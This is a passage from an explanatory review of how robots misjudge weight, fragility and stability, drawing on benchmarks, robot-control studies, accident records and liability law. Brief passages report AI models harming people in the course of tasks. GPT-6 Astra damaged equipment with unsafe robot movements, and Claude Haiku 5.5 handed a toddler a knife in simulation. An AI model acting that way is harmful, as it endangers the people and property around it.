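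3. The software works out how to change the random numbers so that the failure becomes more likely, and changes them slightly in that direction. A penalty keeps them statistically similar to ordinary random numbers, because unusual ones produce impossible videos.
4. It repeats the process ten times and keeps the video with the highest score.

The team tested this with a real robot arm on six tasks, including pouring coffee beans into a bowl, moving an open bag of coffee into a container and putting a knife into a light plastic bowl that tips easily. They first trained the video model further on 100 to 250 recordings of each task, including failures. Then they gave the model only the first images and the robot's movements from 100 recorded failures. Steering the videos raised the share of these failures that the model predicted from 54% to 94%.

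A system that always predicted a spill would catch every spill, so false alarms matter as much as missed spills. The steered videos showed failures for some recordings in which the robot had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that many of these movements were risky and happened to turn out well. That is plausible, but one recording of each movement is not enough to tell. Two other results suggest that the method does not just predict failures regardless of risk. In a simulated driving task where the true odds were known, it raised few false alarms as long as the penalty was in place. With the robot arm, its videos showed no spill from a closed coffee bag or an open bag of sticky sweets.

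The team also used the predictions to improve a policy, pi0.5. They trained it on 40 successful demonstrations of each task, but gave a demonstration a tenth of the normal weight if the steered video of it ended in failure. For example, dropping an open bag from high above the table may work in one demonstration, but lowering it first works more reliably. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%, and it did better on every task than a version trained with equal weights.

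The method finds only failures that someone has described in words and that resemble something in the model's training data. A driving model that had not been trained on collisions could not generate one, no matter how strongly the researchers steered it. In one example, the other car vanished. Each video also takes minutes to generate, which is acceptable when choosing training data but far too slow for a robot already holding an object.

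### Fill level and uneven weight

A depth camera can measure the widths in the formulas, but often not the height of the centre of mass or the gap below the rim, because both depend on the contents. Even in an open mug, the liquid is hidden from a camera at table height. Seo and colleagues varied the amount of coffee in their open bag and left it partly out of view, so the same images and movement could lead to a spill in one trial and not in another, and the best possible prediction was a probability.

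If the robot doesn't know how full a vessel is, it can treat it as nearly full while carrying it and as empty when letting go. With an acceleration limit of 1 m/s², a mug filled to about 8 mm below the rim won't spill even if sloshing doubles the rise of the liquid. Moving the mug 50 cm takes 1.4 seconds at that limit, only half a second longer than the 0.9 seconds it takes at 2.5 m/s². Treating the vessel as empty is safer at release because the empty bottle in the earlier table had both the lowest tipping angle and the least resistance to a push.

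Uneven weight has no such remedy, because the robot does not know which side is heavy. If the contents have settled so that the centre of mass is off the axis by a distance e, the tangent of the tipping angle on that side falls to (b − e)/h. For a bottle-sized container with b = 3.5 cm and h = 10 cm, an offset of 1 cm lowers the angle from 19 to 14 degrees, and a photograph of the outside would not show the offset. In the case of the knife and the bowl, a 40-gram bowl with a base radius of 3 cm tips if a 60-gram knife leans on its rim with the knife's centre of mass more than 2 cm beyond the edge of the base. The position of the knife's centre of mass depends on how heavy the handle is compared with the blade.

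Once a robot with a force sensor in its wrist has lifted an object, it can divide the twisting load by the weight to find the horizontal distance from the wrist to the object's centre of mass. For a 525-gram bottle, a 1 cm change in this distance changes the twisting load by about 0.05 N·m. Tilting the object slightly and measuring again gives the height of the centre of mass. If the sensor is too coarse, the robot can set the object down, open its fingers a few millimetres and check whether the object leans before moving its hand away.

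## What intuitive-physics benchmarks say about gripping and placing

Judging whether a tower will fall is one example of intuitive physics, the everyday ability to foresee how objects will move, fall, collide or hold together. Researchers have built many tests of it for foundation models. Most use pictures or videos and involve no robot, so it is cheap to test another model once the questions exist. Chow, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *PhysBench*, scored 75 models. It is tempting to read such scores as a forecast of how a robot will treat a glass or an egg. Written out, the argument is:

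1. The tests measure how well a model understands the physical world.
2. Robots drop, crush and topple objects because the models that control them lack this understanding.
3. Therefore, a robot controlled by a model with a higher score will handle objects more safely.

Chow and colleagues come close to making this argument when they count mishandled fragile objects among the errors that result from a poor understanding of the physical world. Gundawar and colleagues similarly reason that a robot may fail to lift a heavy object it judges to be light. Both premises are only partly true.

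### What the tests ask

One kind of test is based on research showing that infants look longer at events that surprise them. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 realistic simulated videos, some of which show something impossible. An object might vanish while hidden, change shape, jump from place to place or pass through another object. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path towards a brick. In the possible version it hits the brick and changes course, and in the impossible version it rolls straight through. A matching pair of videos leaves out the brick, which makes rolling straight on the possible outcome, so a model can't do well just by recognising the ball's path.

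Researchers ask VLMs whether each video is plausible. Models that predict video can't answer questions, so researchers measure how far each prediction differs from what happens next and treat a larger error as greater surprise. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that this method assumes a model that has captured real physics will make smaller errors on possible events than on impossible ones.

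Older benchmarks tested motion prediction. CLEVRER (2019) shows simple shapes colliding, and a typical question is whether two of them would still have collided if a third had not been there. In Physion (2021), a model predicts from the start of a video of a simulated scene, such as a row of dominoes, whether one marked object will touch another.

PhysBench has 10,002 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about the properties of objects, their positions and movements, the surrounding scene, and events such as collisions and flowing liquids. The properties include mass, friction, stiffness and elasticity. A question about elasticity might show several balls dropped from the same height and ask which is the most elastic.

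PAC Bench, by Gundawar and colleagues, tests judgments closer to those a robot has to make. Besides properties, it covers affordances, which are the actions an object allows, such as stacking, and constraints, which are conditions that prevent an action. In one item, a humanoid robot's cameras show a plate, and the question is whether food can be kept on it. The right answer is no, because the plate is upside down. Other items use simulated scenes, such as one where the block to be picked up is supporting another block. The team found significant gaps in the models' understanding of such basic conditions.

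*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) requires models to answer with a number. A model receives a video a few seconds long and one true measurement, such as the width of a ball, and might have to estimate the ball's speed at a given moment. If the ball is 6 cm wide and spans 60 pixels, each pixel corresponds to 1 mm, so a speed of 500 pixels per second is 0.5 m/s. The score depends on how many of ten error limits, ranging from 90% down to 5%, the estimate falls within. An estimate that is 45% off falls within five of them and scores 50 out of 100.

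| Test | Best model in the original study | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2 | V-JEPA 2, 57.5% | 96.4% | 50% |
| PhysBench | GPT-4o, 49.5% | 95.9% | 25% |
| QuantiPhy | GPT-5.1, 53.1 points | 55.6 points | not applicable |

V-JEPA 2 is a video prediction model. Among the VLMs tested on IntPhys 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 55.6%. These scores overstate typical performance because Bordes and colleagues report each model's best result from about a dozen runs. But all the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

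### How much of a score is physics

A model can do well on one test of intuitive physics and poorly on another. The first version of V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys test but 53.8% on IntPhys 2, although both test whether models can spot impossible events. The IntPhys 2 videos have realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Perhaps V-JEPA had learned only how simple scenes usually unfold. Or it may have learned some physics but lost track of the hidden objects, because IntPhys 2 requires more short-term memory. We can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone. Models trained on block towers also transferred poorly.

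Chow and colleagues traced models' mistakes on PhysBench mainly to errors in perceiving the images and a lack of knowledge. Only the lack of knowledge fits the first premise. A model that misjudges which of two balls bounced higher may still be able to explain elasticity correctly.

A model can also get a good score without observing much. Li and colleagues repeated 161 of their questions without the video. GPT-5.1 scored 56.1 with the video and 39.0 without it, so about 70% of its score came from the wording of the question and the model's knowledge of typical sizes and speeds. GPT-5 scored higher without the video (50.8) than with it (34.2).

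The team then multiplied the given measurement by factors ranging from 0.001 to 700. The right answer changes by the same factor, but the models mostly kept giving realistic values, and GPT-5.1's score fell to 15.4. Favoring realistic values is partly sensible, because multiplying by 700 turns a 6 cm ball into a 42 m one. But robots often handle objects that differ several-fold from the typical example. The full drink bottle weighs 21 times as much as the empty one. A model that relies more on its estimate for a typical bottle than on a reading from the robot's wrist sensor will choose the wrong grip for one of them.

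### What a gripper needs besides a correct answer

In most of these tests, a model makes a choice or a comparison, but a gripper's controller needs a force in newtons. PAC Bench sorts weights into classes such as light, medium and heavy. A model could classify every object correctly and still be unable to estimate whether gripping a paper cup takes 0.5 N or 5 N. PhysBench has the same limitation when a model picks the stiffest of several objects.

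QuantiPhy tests numerical estimates, but only of the sizes, speeds and accelerations of rigid objects. Size estimates are useful for placing objects if they are accurate enough. For example, the empty drink bottle tips at 19 degrees. If a model overestimates the radius of the bottle's base by 45%, an error that would earn 50 points on QuantiPhy, it calculates a tipping angle of 27 degrees. A robot that relied on this angle could leave the bottle on a slope too steep for it to stand on.

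Watching also differs from acting in that the model's answer doesn't affect how the silver ball rolls. A robot has to choose one of countless possible movements, and each movement changes the scene. If the gripper nudges a cup while closing, for example, the planned grasp no longer fits. Acting also has an advantage, because the robot can feel an object's weight and stiffness as soon as it touches it, while a model watching a video can't.

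Average accuracy is a poor measure when one mistake can destroy something. Suppose a robot puts away 20 wine glasses and breaks every glass it misjudges. If it judges each glass correctly 95% of the time, it has only a 36% chance of finishing without breaking any. With 99% accuracy, the chance is 82%. An average also doesn't show which objects a model gets wrong. A model that misjudges ten sponges out of a hundred objects has the same accuracy as one that misjudges ten glasses, but the robot will do much less harm with the first.

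Many wrong answers are harmless, so a benchmark score can't be converted directly into a breakage rate. An egg's safe force range is wide enough for a rough estimate to work, and DeliGrasp's overestimates of mass even helped by adding a safety margin.

### Tests that include a robot

A policy trained on open-or-closed gripper labels, like many of those in ManiPhysicsBench, could crush an egg even if it had an exact estimate of the shell's strength, because the labels don't specify how hard to grip. Missing knowledge, the cause given in the second premise, therefore may not fully explain robots' failures.

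Chow and colleagues tested whether better physical knowledge improves handling, using MOKA, a system in which a VLM directs a robot arm by choosing among marks drawn on the camera image. They fine-tuned one version of the VLM on PhysBench data and gave another their PhysAgent software, which adds a store of physics knowledge and specialised vision models, such as one for estimating depth. PhysAgent raised GPT-4o's score on PhysBench by 18.4%. The robot performed better on five manipulation tasks.

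This supports the argument, but it doesn't show which part of the change helped. A robot that estimates depth better will reach more accurately even if it has learned nothing about mass or friction. The experiment also compares versions of a single system, so it doesn't show whether models with higher test scores generally make better robot controllers. An engineer would want to know that before using a score to predict a robot's performance.

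Maurya, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *IMBench*, followed the path from knowledge to action step by step. Their benchmark has 35 simulated tasks, each built around a physical obstacle that defeats the obvious approach. In one, a thin plate lies flat on a table and the gripper can't get its fingers around it. The solution is to slide the plate until it sticks out over the edge, then pinch the overhanging part and lift. The evaluation has three stages:

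1. The model describes what stands in the way. For the plate, it has to recognise that a grasp from above is impossible.
2. It proposes a sequence of steps, such as push, pinch and lift. Human graders check whether the steps could work.
3. It carries out the task by choosing from a set of ready-made movements. After each one it receives new images, the arm's position and force readings.

GPT-5.5 scored 74.1% on naming constraints, 69.5% on plans and 11.3% on execution. The execution score covers only 16 of the 35 tasks, because running that stage on those alone cost about $1,800. The table breaks the result down for the kinds of task closest to gripping and placing, and for two others where the model had some success.

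| Kind of task | Constraints | Plan | Execution | Execution with exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward shapes and confined grasps | 71.3% | 69.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden properties | 94.2% | 94.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Recovery from slips and collapses | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Stability and balance | 80.5% | 80.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain reactions, such as dominoes | 93.7% | 93.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
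| Miscellaneous | 8.3% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| All tasks | 74.1% | 69.5% | 11.3% | 18.8% |

The miscellaneous tasks suggest that a model can succeed at a later stage without succeeding at the earlier ones. GPT-5.5 rarely planned these tasks correctly but sometimes completed one, perhaps because it could see the result of each movement and try again.

Stability was among the weakest categories for the other four models. They named the constraints correctly in 35% to 65% of cases and planned correctly in 12% to 39%. They often did better on the harder of two balancing tasks, whose instructions encouraged them to think about the centre of mass. This suggests the models had some of the necessary knowledge but did not apply it without a hint. In a task on stacking mixed shapes, models recognised the objects but missed what would make the stack unstable.

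### Missing knowledge or clumsy movement

The drop from 69.5% to 11.3% could mean that GPT-5.5 understands the tasks but can't move precisely enough. To check how much of the drop came from misjudging where objects are, Maurya and colleagues gave the model every object's exact position. Success rose only to 18.8%, so misjudged positions explain a small part of the failure. Because the model had any success on just three of the 16 tasks, this average means that it completed those three every time.

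Weak motor control explains only part of the rest. The model could only choose from the ready-made movements, which may have been too crude for tasks that need exact alignment or timing. A plan can also be correct but leave out the numbers that determine whether it works. In one IMBench task, the robot has to toss a cube into a zone beyond its reach, and "throw the cube towards the zone" is a good plan. At an angle of 45 degrees, a cube needs a speed of 3.1 m/s to land 1 m away at the same height. If the robot throws 10% too fast, the cube lands 21% too far. Choosing the speed takes physical knowledge, but a grader who checks only the steps won't notice if the model lacks that knowledge. Similarly, "grip the paper cup gently" is a correct plan whether the robot presses with 1 N or 5 N.

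Policies trained on the tasks failed in a different way. Maurya and colleagues fine-tuned pi0.5 on demonstrations, and it then completed the easier balancing task 71% of the time. When they shifted the object's centre of mass, its success rate fell to 12%. The policy had learned to balance objects with one weight distribution but not to find the balance point when that distribution changed. This result supports the second premise, because a robot that could work out where the weight was would have a good chance of adapting. But the policy's 71% success rate before the shift also shows that a robot can handle familiar objects fairly well without such understanding.

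IMBench leaves out deformable objects, so it can't measure how well models use knowledge of crushing to choose a suitable grip. The policies tested on it also did not use the force and touch readings it provides.

### What GPT-6 Astra changes

OpenAI released a much stronger general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to control a simulated two-armed robot on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Astra had no training for these tasks. At every step it received three camera images and the positions of the arms, then output where each gripper should go next, and simple software moved the joints.

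Astra completed 22.5% of the attempts, more than any of the 40 trained robot policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which completed 19.3%. Astra had one advantage over those policies, a written description of each task and how the benchmark scores it. GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% with the same controls as Astra, so the interface alone doesn't explain its failures. Given Astra's result, GPT-5.5's low score on IMBench is no longer a good guide to what general models can do.

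Its average conceals enormous differences between tasks.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Stack blocks as instructed in words | 40.0% | 2.7% |
| Build a tower | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4.0% | 42.0% |
| Pour balls into a vase | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0.0% | 59.3% |

Astra did best on tasks where the hard part was working out what to do, and did poorly at pouring and precise placement. In one failed attempt at the tower, its arm knocked over the blocks already stacked while reaching for the next one. A model can recognize that solid objects don't pass through each other, one of the principles in IntPhys 2, and still plan an arm movement that hits a tower.

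Zhang and colleagues describe the failures as limits in physical common sense, but say their observations can't separate missing knowledge from poor perception or interface restrictions. They compared the models on robot tasks rather than physics questions, so their results also don't show whether better intuitive physics caused the jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra.

The team stopped testing on real robots early, after Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe or physically unreasonable movements. Some of these damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. In the trials the team kept, Astra seemed to interpret tasks more reliably than it carried them out.

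Part of the problem is speed. In a pilot test for *VICTR* (2026), Astra planned one to three seconds of movement at a time and made new observations only after the arms had finished moving. A model that works at this pace can't catch a slipping object, even if its estimates of friction are accurate. *VICTR* concludes that Astra already plans well and that physical execution is the bottleneck.

Astra can, however, leave the fast part to a trained policy. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a team at the robotics company Galbot combined it with pi0.5. Astra corrected the target and brought the gripper into a good starting position, then pi0.5 took over. Together they succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks, a figure that isn't comparable with the 22.5% for all 42 tasks. The division of labour makes sense because Astra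 struggled to coordinate the fingers' contacts with the object when it controlled a robot hand directly.

Touch may help further. *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026) reports that Astra can use touch and outperforms VLAs built to use it. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) also presents it as a policy that combines sight and touch. For delicate objects, the important measure is how many of the successful attempts leave the object undamaged, which ManiPhysicsBench measures.

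### Safe in text, unsafe with a robot

A related gap appears when the danger is to people. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, tested five recent Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models almost always behaved safely when given written descriptions of the situations, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

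The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these are not rates to expect in a home. The study also tests whether models recognise dangerous situations, not whether they can judge weight or strength. It is still relevant to whether benchmark scores are evidence of safety, because the same models gave good answers in text and made bad decisions with a robot. A robot has to notice a toddler and a knife in its camera images while doing another task, whereas a written question mentions both.

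### Where physical knowledge did improve handling

In several experiments, robots handled objects better when researchers improved what their models knew or how they used that knowledge. Gao and colleagues' robot completed more tasks after they fine-tuned its VLM on people's judgements of objects. DeliGrasp succeeded more often when GPT-4 estimated an object's properties than when it output a force directly. Exp-Force gripped too hard far less often when researchers gave its VLM measured examples.

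In all three systems, the robot could use what the model produced. The fine-tuned VLM helped a planner choose the right object, and in the other two systems the model's output set the grip force. The examples in Exp-Force also captured the effect of the gripper's soft fingers, which a general question about friction would not cover.

A test could use the same approach. Researchers could name a gripper and a grasp and ask for a force in newtons, instead of asking which of two objects is more fragile. An answer would count as correct only if it fell within the measured safe range. A model that scored well would still need a controller able to apply that force, but its mistakes would correspond to objects that a robot would drop or crush.

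## Property damage and injury from misjudged objects

A robot that misjudges an object can damage other property or injure people, as well as damage the object itself. The same mistake can have very different results. A mug that slides off a counter may bounce on carpet, shatter on tile or scald a toddler with its contents. The table lists what each error can harm, for both overestimates and underestimates.

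| Error | What the robot does | What can go wrong | What it can harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight guessed too low | Grips weakly, moves fast or lifts more than it can carry | Object slips; robot overloads or tips | Object, floor, people, robot |
| Weight guessed too high | Grips hard or declines the job | Weak object breaks or buckles | Object; people, if the contents are dangerous |
| Fragility missed | Squeezes hard or sets down fast | Object cracks or shatters | Object, people nearby |
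| Fragility overstated | Grips weakly or moves slowly | Object slips, or the job takes longer | Object, floor, people |
| Object softer than expected | Squeezes as if it were rigid | Object crumples and may lose its contents | Object, surroundings |
| Object stiffer than expected | Closes the fingers too far | Force rises steeply | Object, gripper |
| Stability overestimated | Lets go in a bad spot or pulls away carelessly | Object tips or spills | Object, its neighbours, people |
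| Stability underestimated | Holds on, checks again or picks another spot | Delay | Usually nothing |

Overestimating and underestimating a property such as stability rarely have equally serious consequences. Suppose checking whether a mug leans before releasing it takes 5 seconds, while cleaning up a spill takes 10 minutes. The check saves time on average whenever the chance of a spill is above 5/600, or about 0.8%. If the mug holds hot coffee and somebody is sitting next to it, the check is worthwhile even when a spill is much less likely.

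Whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate weight depends on the object. Overestimating the weight of an iron pan does no harm, because the pan survives any grip that a household robot is likely to apply. A full paper cup leaves little room for error in either direction. Overestimating fragility is also unsafe, because it leads to weak grips, and a glass that slips usually breaks.

Misjudging an object's stiffness matters most when the gripper controls position rather than force, because the same finger movement presses ten times as hard on an object ten times as stiff.

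One wrong identification can also cause several errors at once. Glass is about 2.5 times as dense as many plastics, so a robot that mistakes a glass jug for a plastic one of the same shape will grip it with only about 40% of the force it needs. The robot will also fail to anticipate that the jug will shatter if dropped. If it mistakes plastic for glass, it will grip too hard and move too carefully, but neither error will break a thick plastic jug.

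### A pan falling from counter height

Suppose a two-finger gripper has to lift a 2 kg iron pan off a hob 0.9 m above the floor. With a friction coefficient of 0.4 and an upward acceleration of 2 m/s², each finger must press with a force of 2 × (9.81 + 2) / (2 × 0.4), or about 29.5 N. This leaves out the twist from holding the pan by its handle, which makes slipping more likely.

If the robot mistakes the pan for an aluminium one and estimates its mass at 1.2 kg, it presses with 17.7 N. Friction can then support only 14 N of the pan's 20 N weight, so the fingers slide up the handle and the pan stays on the hob.

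An estimate of 1.8 kg is more accurate but more dangerous. The grip force is then 26.6 N, which is enough to hold the pan still, but the pan slides whenever the arm accelerates it upward at more than about 0.8 m/s². Slowing a downward movement also accelerates the pan upward. The robot could therefore lift the pan, carry it away from the hob and drop it on the floor while lowering it.

An object dropped from height h lands after √(2h/g) at a speed of √(2gh), with energy mgh. A 2 kg pan dropped from 0.9 m lands after 0.43 seconds at 4.2 m/s, with about 18 joules (J) of energy. If it lands on a foot that compresses by 1 cm, the average force is about 1,800 N, roughly 90 times the pan's weight. A hard floor compresses much less, so the force is higher and a tile may crack. If the pan contains hot oil, the oil can burn someone even if the pan misses them.

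Once the robot drops the pan, a large model is unlikely to react in time. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) showed models short generated videos of accidents and asked for the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from people's by up to 0.75 seconds on average, which is longer than the pan takes to fall. Newer models may be more accurate, but the robot would still have to catch the pan.

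### Glass, hot liquid, pressure and falling robots

A glass that breaks in the gripper can cut someone well after the robot's mistake. Shards fall on the counter and the floor, where a person may step on them or try to pick them up. If the robot doesn't detect the break, it may hand someone the broken glass.

Spilled liquid injures people mainly when it is hot. Water at 60 °C can cause a serious burn in about five seconds, and at 70 °C in about one second. The pouring error that leads to a burn may be small. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a test in which a model has to find the exact video frame where something important happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, a vision-language model that plans a robot's tasks, was off by 0.96 seconds on average. At a pouring rate of 50 ml per second, stopping that late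 adds 48 ml, which raises the surface in a mug with a radius of 4 cm by almost 1 cm. That is enough to fill a comfortable gap below the rim. The test used recorded video, so the error may differ during live pouring.

Whether a spill injures anyone depends on where people are, which isn't a property of the object. A researcher quoted in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives the example of hot water, which a robot may pour into a mug but not onto a hand.

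An aerosol can is easy to misjudge because, like a sealed soda can, it resists a squeeze from flat pads, but the sharp corner of a metal finger can pierce it. The pressurized contents then escape, and many propellants are flammable. The harm may reach everyone sharing the air, unlike when a robot crushes a cereal box and ruins only the box.

Heavy objects can also endanger the robot. If an object is much heavier than expected, an industrial arm may exceed its torque limit and stop, and a legged robot can fall over. Suppose a 40 kg humanoid stands with its toes 10 cm in front of its centre of mass and holds a box 40 cm in front of that centre. The box is 30 cm beyond the toes, so the robot starts to tip once the box weighs more than 40 × 10 / 30, or about 13 kg. It could hold more by leaning back, but only if it anticipated the weight or felt it early enough.

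If the humanoid's centre of mass is 0.7 m above the floor, a fall releases up to 270 J, about 15 times the energy of the falling pan. Cutting the power is a common response to a fault in an industrial arm, but it would make a legged robot more likely to fall because the robot needs its motors to stay upright.

### The bear-repellent accident

On 5 December 2018, a machine at Amazon's warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, burst a 9-ounce can of bear repellent, releasing capsaicin, the irritant in chilli peppers. Youn (2018) reported in *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray* that five hospitals received 24 workers, one of whom was in critical condition, and that 30 more were treated at the scene. According to *OSHA investigates Amazon warehouse bear spray accident that left worker critical* (2018), the spray spread through a confined area on the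 third floor.

Accounts of the cause differ. Officials told Youn that an automated machine had accidentally punctured the can, but according to a video caption in *Bear spray incident at NJ Amazon warehouse shines light on safety record* (2018), the can fell off a shelf. Both could be true if a machine struck or drove over a can that had already fallen. Amazon declined to explain how the damage happened, according to Fox Business' *Amazon bear repellent accident this week wasn’t its first*. The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), opened an investigation that could take up to six months, according to Associated Press' *U.S. reviewing robot accident that injured Amazon workers* (2018). These reports all date from the days after the accident, so they don't include OSHA's eventual conclusions.

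None of them attributes the accident to a wrong estimate of the can's strength or weight. If the machine drove over a fallen can, the mistakes were letting it fall and failing to detect it. If a gripper pierced it, a misjudged property may have contributed. The accident is therefore good evidence that a damaged product can injure dozens of people, but it does little to show that misjudging objects causes such injuries.

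It also shows why a robot needs to know what is inside a container. The same puncture in a can of beans would only have made a mess. According to a Wired report archived by the AI Incident Database (2018), Amazon's warehouses may stock almost any product, including aerosols. But a warehouse robot can scan the barcode and look up the product's weight and hazards instead of guessing the contents from a picture. A kitchen robot often has no such record, especially for leftovers in an unlabelled tub.

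### Few records of misjudged objects

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that US employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of them, mostly with finger amputations or fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mainly caused fractures of the legs and feet. This pattern suggests that the robot itself caught or struck most of the victims, rather than dropping something on them.

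The reports probably omit many cases of misjudged objects, because they cover only severe injuries and employers writing short accounts have little reason to record what the robot's software estimated. If a robot drops a box on someone's foot because it underestimated the weight, the report may mention only the dropped box and the injured foot.

Damaged products should be far more common than injuries. Warehouse operators have good reason to count the items their robots crush or drop, but few of these counts are public, so outsiders cannot compare damage in simulation with damage in a real warehouse. Even a reliable robot could do a lot of damage. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that performs 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of those mistakes might be harmless, such as a failed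 grasp that the robot retries.

The evidence from homes is anecdotal. *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* (Alvy, 2026) summarises a talk by the historian Emily Kate Genatowski, who lived with a Unitree G1 humanoid for a year. The robot broke a good number of cups and vases and all of her wine glasses. Her home insurer thought she was joking when she tried to add the robot to her policy.

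These breakages don't seem to result from misjudging an object's properties. The robot detects obstacles, but it also gestures as it talks, and Alvy attributes the damage to clumsiness. A better estimate of how far its arm reaches might keep the robot from knocking over a wine glass while waving, but a better estimate of the glass's strength wouldn't. Similarly, in tests of GPT-6 Astra on real robots, unsafe movements damaged equipment, but there was no sign that the model had misjudged an object's weight or strength.

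The record of robot accidents may grow quickly as humanoid shipments rise. Rachman and colleagues cite shipments of about 2,500 in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. For now, researchers who want realistic accident scenarios have to base them on human accidents. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, and later Jindal and colleagues built test scenarios from reports of injuries treated at US hospitals. Jindal and colleagues argue that waiting for robots to cause enough accidents would be slow and would lead to deaths.

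### What standards and liability law require

Existing safety standards mostly limit what a robot may do to people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporates much of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification that sets limits for contact between people and robots. ISO/TS 15066 allows a steady force of up to 140 N on a hand or finger, so a robot can stay within the limit and still crush nearly everything in a refrigerator.

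Under the standard, the manufacturer also states how much the robot can carry, and the company that installs it has to assess the risk of a dropped load, including what happens if the gripper loses power. This works well in a factory, where the installer knows every part the robot will lift and can weigh each one beforehand. Nobody can list every object that a robot tidying homes will lift. A researcher quoted by Penn Engineering says of safety limits more generally that older robots could simply shut down at a preset limit because engineers could anticipate most of the risks.

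The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, covers robots that lose their balance while carrying a load. It also requires manufacturers to make sure that a robot's wrong decisions don't create an unacceptable risk. The standard doesn't set a required accuracy for estimating the properties of unfamiliar objects, so a manufacturer can meet that requirement without good estimates, for instance by limiting the robot to known objects or having it ask a person.

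The EU's new product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Even a manufacturer that was not negligent must compensate people for injuries and property damage caused by its defective products. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, so a family could claim for broken wine glasses but a warehouse could not claim for damaged stock. It also drops the old €500 threshold, which would have excluded most claims for broken crockery.

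The owner still has to show that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. One broken glass is poor proof, because careful people break glasses too. A defect would be easier to prove in a robot that crushes every paper cup. A court can presume a defect if one seems likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The directive thus gives manufacturers a financial reason to improve how robots judge objects, but doesn't require any particular test of that judgement.

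Alvy asks who would be responsible if a robot waved back at someone in a shop and swept the goods off a shelf. The developer of the underlying model may try to stay out of the dispute. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including uses where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. A company's terms can influence which uses a court considers foreseeable, but under the directive they can't remove its liability to an injured person.

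### Can models follow a stated handling limit?

If a model can't be trusted to judge every object, an engineer can give it explicit limits. Jindal and colleagues tested this in ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark from Google DeepMind. In one part, the model receives a written rule about the robot's body, for example that each arm can lift 10 kg, that objects between 10 and 20 kg require both arms, and that the robot can't lift anything heavier. The model then has to point to the objects in a generated picture that satisfy the rule. Other rules concern fragile objects, liquids, heat or the shape of the gripper.

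The test contains 164 pairs of rules and pictures. A response counts as a violation if any of its points falls inside a box that people drew around a forbidden object. In September 2025, models violated the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They had the most trouble with the shape and type of the gripper. In one example, the gripper was a simple clamp that couldn't hold objects whose centre of mass was far to one side, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose an unsafe place to grasp. A heavy pan held by the end of its handle poses the same problem.

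The same models did much better with written descriptions of accidents in another part of ASIMOV-2.0, where they identified the most likely type of injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging whether an action was safe was 74%. When the scenarios were videos instead of text, accuracy in recognising risks dropped by 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5.

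More reasoning before answering generally reduced violations, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports the same for Google DeepMind's own model. Jindal and colleagues then trained a model on 200 further examples to list every object in the picture and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before pointing. The trained model broke the rules less often than any of the other models, and its written reasoning was half as long.

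Scores have risen sharply since then. In April, Graesser and Xu (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that the new model followed limits such as "don't handle liquids" much better than its predecessor. In July, Hansen and Xu announced that Gemini Robotics ER 2 did better still and beat other leading models. Utomo (2026) gives the figures from their chart in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post for the software company eesel. The second column shows results from a separate test of whether the model detects people within a metre of the robot.

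| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects nearby people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

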